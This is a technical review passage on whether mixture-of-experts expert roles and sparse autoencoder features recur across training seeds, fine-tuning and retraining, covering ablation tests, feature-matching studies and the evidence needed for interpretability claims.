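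Other evidence suggests that trained experts are easy to replace. Huang and colleagues took three released language models and randomised the routing in one of the deeper layers. Average accuracy on five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. But they did not compare this with removing that layer's experts altogether. If removal lowered accuracy by about as much, the small drop would mean that a single layer matters little, not that its experts are alike. The same test lowered accuracy by 3.3 points in a model whose layers had acquired their experts by early use, compared with 1.3 in a standard model of the same size.

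Random routing does more damage when it affects several layers. The vision models in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) performed far worse when random routers replaced the trained ones in enough consecutive layers.

Small changes to a trained router can also make a model perform worse. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* reports a test in which a trained Deep model had to reuse its first choice of experts in all three rounds. The rounds already selected almost the same experts, but perplexity still rose from 34.62 to 37.26, an increase more than three times the full range across the 15 separately trained runs. Switching off all the experts in a Wide model raised perplexity from 33.9 to 494.5, which shows that the experts matter together but not that each needs its own role. Ternovtsii and Bilak's interventions on single experts, which changed the probabilities of particular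 words, are better evidence for individual roles.

How much the choice of experts matters also depends on the token. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, ran correct solutions to maths problems through Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the final layer, they compared the router's usual set of eight experts with 32 other sets of eight drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. For each set, they measured the probability that the model gave to the actual next token.

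| Average probability with the other sets | Share of tokens | Probability with the usual set | Probability with the best set tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

For most tokens, changing the experts had almost no effect. The method of grouping partly guarantees this, since a token enters the top group only if the other sets of experts do well on it. For the hardest 7% of tokens, the best set raised the probability of the correct token by about 20 points. That figure is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 33 sets after seeing the answer. Even so, the differences between sets show that these experts contribute different things. The same pattern appeared in gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE.

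Yoon and colleagues also explain why training can leave better choices unused. Experts the router doesn't select don't affect the loss, so training never measures how well they would have done. The router can therefore keep improving its current division of labour even when another would work better. Two runs that begin with different divisions can each keep their own, even if one is slightly worse.

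## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features from different seeds?

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model from different seeds usually share some features but not all. The shared fraction has ranged from about 1% to 80%, depending largely on the type of SAE, its size and the amount of training data. SAEs are a useful comparison because, like an MoE layer, they can activate only a few of many units for each token. Researchers have also tested repeatability across seeds far more thoroughly for SAE features than for MoE experts.

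### How a TopK SAE works

An SAE takes a vector x from inside a model, such as one token's vector in one layer, and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions. The TopK version needs two equations:

z = TopK(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + d

W has one row for each feature, so Wx + b gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to 0. Each column of D is one feature's direction. The second equation adds up the selected features' directions, each multiplied by its score, and a vector d that is the same for every input. Training adjusts W, b, D and d to bring x̂ as close to x as possible.

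For example, suppose x = (2, 1), k = 1, and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). If W uses the same directions and b and d are zero, the scores are 2, 1 and 2.2. The SAE selects the third feature and outputs 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.76, 1.32).

The scores come from the same formula as a router's, but a feature only adds one fixed direction, while an expert runs a small network on the token. SAEs also have far more units, often tens of thousands for a single layer. Researchers usually train SAEs on a finished model, so two SAEs with different seeds receive identical vectors and have the same target, whereas experts develop along with the rest of their model.

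### How many features return?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025, later at ICLR 2026), Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the initial weights.

SAE features have no natural order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm to match them across seeds, once by the rows of W, which determine what activates a feature, and once by the columns of D, which determine what it adds. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For random vectors with 512 entries, its average absolute value is about 0.035, so chance would produce almost no matches.

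By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

Some features recur across seeds much more often than others, which the averages don't show. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would have had no counterpart (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013).

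*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measured these differences with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features and used 64 per token. The paper calls a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs have a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% do. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, well above the 42% for Pythia-160M, but the matching rule was looser because it compared only the columns of D.

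The results also depended on the type of SAE. The ReLU version in the table keeps every positive score and limits total activity with a penalty. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. A perfect reconstruction would explain 100% of the variance.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
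|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In these four settings, SAEs that reconstructed the activity better had less repeatable features. The trade-off isn't strict, since JumpReLU and TopK SAEs each explained 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU features were unstable, compared with 11.8% of the TopK features.

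Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs than with TopK ones. Among TopK SAEs, larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap. Longer training increased it, though in the GPT-2 experiments the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### What can recur when single features don't

Two SAEs can represent the same part of a model's activity with different features. For example, three features from one run might point at 0°, 120° and 240° in a plane, while three from another run point at 60°, 180° and 300° in the same plane. Either set can produce any point in the plane by scaling and adding at most two of its directions. But the closest directions from different runs are 60° apart (a cosine of 0.5), so none of the features match.

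The unstable features in GPT-2 partly fit this picture. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors uses, was 59% to 65% of the maximum, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. This agreement is most informative for the first few directions, because a subspace with more than half of all dimensions would capture much of almost any set of vectors.

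The researchers then tested whether crowding alone could make features unstable. They built artificial data from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but the features they learned for the crowded 20 reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. Crowding can therefore cause instability, though the experiment doesn't show that it causes all the instability in real models.

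Unstable features also contributed less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing a set of stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Activation frequency can't explain this, because stable features were active only about 2.4 times as often.

This finding suggests a way to build more repeatable SAEs. The researchers pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred across runs most often, and briefly trained an SAE built from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

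### Good descriptions of features that don't return

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether the description predicted which passages activated it. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, where guessing would score 0.5. But that description did not fit the feature paired with it in the other SAE, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the first and a vague description about characters inside longer words.

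As a baseline, the researchers in the GPT-2 study also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 that still had its random starting weights. Descriptions of these SAEs' features could still score highly, perhaps because even an untrained network gives different words different vectors. But hardly any of the features were stable across seeds, a failure that the description scores alone would not have shown.

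### Do matched features have the same effect?

In Li's November 2026 ablation test on vision models, removing either feature of a matched pair had nearly the same effect in 12% to 70% of pairs. This is unlikely to be chance, because no pair passed the test when Li matched features to those of SAEs with frozen random directions or shuffled the matches among trained features.

To see why well-aligned features can fail, Li compared what the two features add to the layer's vectors. Relative to the size of the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is:

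1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ measures how similarly their activity varies across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c = 0.95, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the difference is 2 − 1.33 = 0.67, well above the limit of 0.25. The features point in nearly the same direction, but they are active on different parts of an image too often to meet the limit.

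A rule based on this formula mispredicted only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, although Li added it after scoring the main comparisons. The rule also takes less compute than the full test because it doesn't run the later layers.

The pass rate also varied with dictionary size here. In one layer of the vision model DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed when each SAE had 6,144 features, and 70% passed when each had 3,072. Even in the smaller SAEs, only 368 of 640 sampled features passed when paired with their matches in all four other seeds.

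### Why did one study match fewer than 4% of features?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of TopK features between seeds. They mainly studied pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, but the figures were also low for unpruned models. They suggest that a low rate should be expected with large dictionaries, but the table, which covers only unpruned models, gives little support for this explanation.

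| Study and model | Features per SAE | Training tokens | Features matched in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borobia and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B | 9,216 | 1.5 million | 2.7% |
| Borobia and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 16,384 | 1.5 million | 2.3% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion | 42% |

All three studies set the cosine threshold at 0.7, so the threshold doesn't explain the gap. Dictionary size doesn't explain it either, because smaller dictionaries usually overlap more. Borobia and colleagues used a different matching rule, which required two features to be each other's nearest neighbour by the columns of D. But Paulo and Belrose got similar results from two ways of matching, and their rule was stricter because it also required the rows of W to agree.

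The amount of training data is a more likely cause. Borobia's team trained each SAE on 1.5 million tokens, less than 1/5,000 of the 8 billion used for the Pythia-160M SAEs. The team's SAEs left 36% to 41% of the variance unexplained in unpruned models, compared with about 11% for the TopK SAEs on GPT-2.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of data more directly, using Paulo and Belrose's rule to compare SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the fraction of shared features rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed nearly as well as the fully trained one, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee repeatable features.

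Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data and didn't compare seeds. Two of their three example pairs have the same feature number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. If so, SAEs from different seeds might agree less than these did.

Too little data may not explain every low figure. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) found that ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M shared fewer than 2% of their features. Penalising large weights raised this to about 35% of the features still in use, but only about 1,700 of 16,384 were still in use at the setting examined most closely. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that much of the benefit came from the smaller effective dictionary.

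Conversely, a common starting point can make features look more repeatable than they are. Borobia and colleagues matched 67% of features between an SAE trained on Gemma 3 and one trained on a pruned copy, far more than between SAEs trained from two seeds on the unpruned model. They take this as evidence that many features survive pruning.

But they used seed 0 as the reference for these comparisons. If both SAEs started from seed 0, some features may match only because they stayed close to the same starting directions. This could also explain why rarely active features appeared to survive best, since training would have changed them least. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that all started from the same seed.

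### SAEs on separately trained models

Comparing SAEs from two separately trained models is harder because the models can represent the same information in different coordinates. *PhysSAE* (2026) shows why SAE seeds and network seeds need separate tests. It trains three SAEs on each network in a set of networks that solve differential equations. Features from SAEs on the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine of about 0.35. But a summary measure of where causal effects were concentrated was stable across networks trained from different seeds. In the terms used for experts, this supports claim (c), that overall statistics return, but not claim (b), that the same roles return under new indices.

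The coordinates can differ by a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. A quarter turn, for example, takes the vector (2, 1) to (−1, 2). The row (1, 0) reads 2 from the original vector but −1 from the rotated one. If the row also makes a quarter turn, to (0, 1), it reads 2 again. In general, if R is a rotation and Rᵀ reverses it, then:

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx

A model can therefore store its vectors in rotated coordinates and compute the same result, as long as all the weights that read and write them rotate too.

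*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested for such rotations in nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. In the middle and later layers, an SAE trained on one model reconstructed another model's activity less accurately than simply predicting the average vector. McCann then ran the same text through each pair of models and fitted one rotation per layer to bring their vectors as close together as possible. With these rotations applied, the SAEs explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

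This recovery is weaker evidence for matching features than it seems. In McCann's smaller toy model, an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise that had the same mean and covariance as the real activity but otherwise contained none of the model's features. A rotation that aligns the mean and covariance of two models' activity could therefore restore good reconstruction even if many individual features differed.

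A better test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both models. McCann ran both models' activity through one SAE and correlated each feature's strength between the two models across tokens. The rotation recovered a real but incomplete correspondence. Before it, the average correlation in each layer was between 0.01 and 0.08. Afterwards, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features had correlations above 0.5.

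McCann also concludes that the rotations are uniformly random, a claim that the accompanying post *Features of SAEs are universal* singles out for scrutiny. But before any rotation, the features of SAEs from different models already had best matches with an average cosine above 0.9 in most layers, and a random rotation should have destroyed that similarity. Shared initial weights could explain it, because McCann used only about 65,000 tokens per model and the SAEs might have changed little. Neither experiment included an MoE model, and McCann leaves models with more than 10 billion parameters for future work.

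### What carries over to experts

We can infer little from the SAE percentages about how often an expert's role will reappear with a new seed. Experts are much larger units, load balancing affects how inputs are divided among them, and a new seed changes the whole model around them. But comparing experts across seeds can raise the same problems.

A group of units can recur across runs even when its individual members don't. Suppose four experts handle nearly all the code in each of two runs. In the first run they divide it by programming language, and in the second by type of token (comments, names, numbers and punctuation). Claim (b) then fails for each expert but holds for the group. A researcher could check this by measuring how many of the group's tokens in one run go to a single group in the other.

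Lucky matches are an even greater risk for groups than for pairs, because a layer with 64 experts has 635,376 possible groups of four.

McCann's method could also help compare the router rows of separately trained MoE models, by first fitting a rotation between the models' coordinates.

Descriptions of experts, like descriptions of features, need to be checked against models retrained from different seeds, because a label can predict one expert's activity very well even if no retrained model has a similar expert.

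## What may an interpretability study claim about an expert?

Suppose a researcher studies one layer of a trained model and reports that "expert 21 handles mathematics". Readers could take this sentence in four ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Scope | Meaning | Evidence needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint | In these saved weights, expert 21 does work that mathematical text depends on | Traffic counts, and the effect of removing the expert on mathematical and other text | Removing it harms mathematics no more than removing an equally busy expert |
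| This run | Expert 21 still does that work at later checkpoints | The same tests at those checkpoints | The tokens move to other experts, or removal stops mattering |
| This recipe | Every run with this architecture, data and settings produces a mathematics expert at some index | The same tests on matched experts in runs from several seeds | One run without such an expert |
| MoE models in general | Every recipe tends to produce a mathematics expert | Several runs each of many recipes | A recipe whose runs usually lack one |

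The two broadest versions omit the expert's index, 21, because an index has no meaning outside its own run. The recipe version applies claim (b), that the same roles reappear under new indices, to a single role.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on how models develop during training, points out that most analyses of circuits (groups of components that perform a task together) cover a single model, and often a single checkpoint. Such studies provide direct evidence only about the first version.

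### Why a traffic count isn't enough

Even the claim about one checkpoint needs more than routing data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes associations from the effects of interventions. "Mathematical tokens often go to expert 21" is an association. Removing the expert is an intervention that shows the effect of its removal on the tested prompts. Automatically written labels also count as associations, because they can predict when a component is active without showing what it contributes.

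The invented figures below show how traffic can mislead.

| Expert | Share of mathematical tokens received | Rise in loss on mathematics after removal | Rise in loss on other text after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 60% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 15% | 0.30 | 0.01 |

Expert 21 receives most of the mathematical tokens, but the model barely depends on it, perhaps because another expert supplies the same information. Expert 40 is equally important for all text. Expert 8 has the strongest evidence for a mathematical role, although it would rank last by traffic.

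Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict the effect of removing an expert. Developers often use such statistics for pruning, which means deleting experts to save memory. The audit covered OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with five layers from each and four statistics:

- how often the router selects the expert
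- the expert's average routing weight when selected
- the size of its activations
- how much those activations vary

This gave 60 combinations of statistic and layer. For each one, the researchers took 200 token positions from Wikipedia text and ranked the experts active at each position. They removed the highest-ranked expert at that position, measured the rise in next-token loss, and then did the same for the lowest-ranked. If the statistic is a good guide, the first rise should usually be larger. They summarised the result as:

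d = average of (rise for highest − rise for lowest) / standard deviation of that difference

No combination passed the test, and the largest effect size (d) was 0.222. If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of that size would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more at only about 59% of positions.

However, this result does not rule out a weak relationship. With 200 positions, a combination needed a d of about 0.22 to pass, so the test would usually miss a weak link. For activation size, d was positive in 14 of the 15 layers and averaged 0.06. For selection frequency, it was positive in 10 of the 15 and averaged 0.03. These figures suggest at most a very weak relationship, too weak to identify which expert matters for a given token.

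Engmann and colleagues also ran a control to show that their method could detect a real effect, but the control contrasts only weakly with their other results. When they ranked experts by their routing weight on the token itself, d reached 0.231 in OLMoE's last layer, hardly larger than the 0.222 they dismissed as noise. They discounted the 0.222 because a second, rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.036, above the corrected threshold of 0.0025. The control's p-value on that test was 0.019, which is also above its own corrected threshold of 0.01.

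### When removal seems to do nothing

An expert can have a role even if removing it has little effect. Engmann and colleagues removed up to seven of the eight active experts from one OLMoE layer at a time. Removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, and by 0.431 in the last layer.

Even there, the median rise in loss was below 0.02. At the worst-hit 5% of positions, however, the loss rose by at least 2.6, so the probability of the correct token fell to about a fourteenth of its former value or less. A study that averages over ordinary text could easily miss an expert that is essential for a few tokens.

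*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a related problem called overdetermination, in which several pathways could each produce the same behaviour alone. The behaviour then stays the same when one pathway is removed, but changes when all of them are. Researchers therefore need to remove groups of experts as well as single ones.

The audit measured general importance, so it didn't test whether an expert with a large share of mathematical traffic matters for mathematics in particular. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its model has 128 experts per layer and runs eight per token. The researchers used routing to define families of experts, and recorded the role they expected each family to have before removing anything. They counted an effect only if it exceeded that of removing the same number of random experts. One family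 passed, but the other apparent modules did not.

Some single experts have specific effects. When Ternovtsii and Bilak gave one of their small models the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert in layer 6 cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This is strong evidence about that prompt, but a claim about medical text would need tests on many prompts that weren't used to choose the expert.

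*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* separates these two steps. Its method corrupts the subject of a factual statement, then restores parts of the model's original activity to see which bring back the correct answer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, tracing one set of facts pointed to layer 44, and tracing a separate set identified expert 69 in that layer as a recurring contributor.

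### Do roles survive fine-tuning?

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't renumber experts, so expert 21 in the fine-tuned model developed from expert 21 in the original. Whether they have the same role seems to depend on how much the new training differs from the old.

Zhou and colleagues provide the most reassuring evidence. They ranked experts by their importance for each type of text before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.99 in OLMoE and 0.91 in Instella, another open MoE model. For individual neurons, it was 0.97 and 0.85. Later stages of training barely changed the expert or neuron rankings. These results, OpenMoE's early settling and the small effect of Xin's late changes suggest that light further training leaves most experts in similar roles.

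Training on a new mix of languages can change more. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, continued training two models on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English. If h and e are an expert's average routing probabilities on Hebrew and English, its language score is:

(h − e) / (h + e)

An expert counted as language-specific if its score was above 0.1 or below −0.1, so it had to favour one language by only about 22%. The number of language-specific experts fell from 72 to 41 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and from 34 to 1 in Nemotron-3-Nano.

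But the researchers averaged each index's scores over all the layers, so these counts don't describe real experts. Expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. If one scored 0.6 and the other −0.6, the average would be 0 and index 5 would count as shared between the languages.

The layer-by-layer results do not have this problem. Before the extra training, both models sent Hebrew tokens to a narrow set of experts in their final layers. Afterwards, they spread these tokens more widely, although some concentration remained in Qwen3. A list of "Hebrew experts" made from either original model would therefore need to be checked again after the extra training.

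Fine-tuning can change an expert's inputs, its outputs or both:

- *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning sent many tokens to different experts. The paper's own method kept the routing almost unchanged but altered the experts' outputs more.
- *Audio-DeepThinker* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on a model with 128 experts per layer. In a late layer, the router changed about three times as much as the experts did. In the first layer, the experts changed more.
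- *AME-TS* (2026) fine-tuned forecasting models on sales data. In a standard MoE model, agreement with the original routing fell from about 0.73 to 0.40. The paper's own model, which guides routing by the type of pattern in the data, stayed much more consistent.

Routing figures alone can exaggerate or hide a change in an expert's role. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that about 10% of the active experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B changed after each reinforcement-learning update, for the same text. If none of these changes reversed, about 35% of the original choices would remain after ten updates. But the router can switch back and forth between experts with nearly equal scores, so the lasting change could be much smaller.

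Conversely, an expert's routing can stay nearly the same while its internal computation changes. Zhou and colleagues found 240 cases during OLMoE's pretraining in which at most 5% of the routing moved between experts while the ranking of neurons changed noticeably. The same was true on new text in 209 of them.

### From one run to every run

Testing one model on more text can't show what another seed would produce. In their study of a new router design, *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) therefore trained three seeds of each version and treated each seed as one observation when comparing designs. They used repeated samples of text only to measure uncertainty within a single model.

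Three seeds can reveal a large, consistent effect. In one family of models, the new design made later routing 19.4 percentage points more predictable, with a 95% interval from 13.2 to 25.6. In the other family, the interval for the change in average benchmark scores ran from −1.66 to +1.35 points, so the experiment couldn't show whether scores rose or fell.

A claim about every run needs far more seeds than most studies have. Suppose a role returns in all n runs tested. The lowest return rate that this result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/n):

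| Runs tested, all containing the role | Lowest plausible return rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

In Smithline and Mascioli's arithmetic models, one expert leaned towards adding 7 in all five seeds. This is good evidence of a tendency, but a role that is missing from four runs in ten could still appear in all five by chance. Their main illustration of expert roles shows seed 42, which they identify as the most specialised run, and they show the other four as well. If they had published only seed 42, readers would have expected much sharper roles than the recipe usually produces.

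It is also hard to generalise about MoE models because their recipes differ. Fan and colleagues found no specialisation by topic in a model that routed each token separately, but weak specialisation when the router assigned whole sequences. "Experts specialise by topic" is therefore false as a general rule, even if it is true of one well-studied model. The five pretrained models that Wang and colleagues examined also give little support for a universal list of roles that people would recognise.

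### Does a vague enough label always recur?

A sceptic could object that role stability is an empty idea, because a loose enough description will fit an expert in each run. For example, every model has an expert that "handles text", and nearly every model will have one that "often handles technical material".

The objection is statistical. Suppose each of a layer's 64 experts has the same independent chance of fitting a label by luck.

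| Chance that one expert fits | Chance that some expert fits in one run | Chance that this happens in both runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 47% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.4% |

Finding the same role in two runs is informative only if the label is strict enough that an expert could fail to fit it. Researchers should therefore fix the labels, the level of detail and the passing score before they look at the second run. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) explains that recording such choices in advance separates tests of a hypothesis from exploration, in which the data can influence each decision. As McCann argues, a claim that misses a threshold set beforehand has failed, and its author can't quietly replace it with a weaker one.

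For example, the rule could require that an expert receive at least 40% of the digits in new text, and that removing it hurt performance on digits at least three times as much as on other tokens. If the best expert in the second run receives only 25%, that run hasn't reproduced the role. The researcher may still report a weaker tendency, but only as a new hypothesis to test in a third run.

A study also needs baselines, because networks that have learned nothing can still yield good labels, as the SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 showed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found the same in many settings, especially with larger models.

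When the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the descriptions' scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that a consistent vector for each word is enough to produce a good label. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers.

For experts, different baselines answer different questions:

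- Shuffling the assignments of tokens to experts shows how well a label would fit by luck.
- Giving the router of a trained model new random weights shows how much structure comes from the token vectors alone, since even a random router will send some experts more digits than others.
- Training a new model with a frozen random router shows whether the role depends on the router learning, although the rest of the network can still adapt to it.

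When Fan and colleagues routed whole sequences, learned and frozen routers produced similar assignments across exam subjects. A topic label that fitted an expert in the learned model would therefore be poor evidence that the router had learned to recognise the topic, because a frozen router can produce a similar pattern.

These precautions don't fully answer the sceptic, because people still choose the labels. Registering a label doesn't make it precise. Researchers who have read earlier studies will also tend to pick categories known to recur, such as digits and punctuation, so a high success rate may reflect the choice of categories more than the stability of the layer. A role may also recur in every run but go unnoticed because nobody has a word for it.

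Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. Likewise, a list of labels reveals only the differences it was built to detect. Researchers can reduce how much their results depend on the labels by reporting them at several levels of detail, along with a measure that needs no labels, such as NMI between the two runs' experts. But they still have to choose the text, and a role that rarely appears in it will have little effect on the results.

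### Do seeds matter if only one model is deployed?

The opposite objection is that other seeds don't matter in practice. A company serves its users one set of weights, so it needs to know what expert 21 does in that model, not whether another run would have produced a similar expert.

The objection is correct for claims about that checkpoint. A finding that removing expert 21 reliably harms mathematics and little else would hold even if no other run had a mathematics expert. An engineer investigating a fault in the deployed model should use computing time to test more prompts and interventions rather than to train new models.

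The objection fails when someone reuses the findings after retraining. Suppose an engineer found 16 of a layer's 64 experts that the old model could spare, and the new model, trained from another seed, has four experts that are essential for mathematics. The old list is now effectively a random choice of 16. The chance that it misses all four is:

(48 × 47 × 46 × 45) / (64 × 63 × 62 × 61) = 0.31

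The list therefore has a 69% chance of deleting at least one of them, even if the new run reproduced every role perfectly.

A bad pruning list could pass a quick check in OLMoE's early layers, because those layers tolerated the loss of almost any active experts at single token positions. But permanent pruning affects every token, and the damage could add up across layers or fall on rare but important inputs.

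When a model is retrained, it can be hard to notice that a monitor is outdated. Suppose a developer logs every use of expert 21 because that expert responded to dangerous chemistry before retraining. In a balanced layer, all experts are used about equally often, so the monitor would still record a normal amount of activity, but from unrelated text. Edits aimed at the old index would likewise change an expert with a different role.

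Fine-tuning the deployed model is a milder case because the expert indices carry over and the old list is a reasonable first guess. The list still needs new removal tests.
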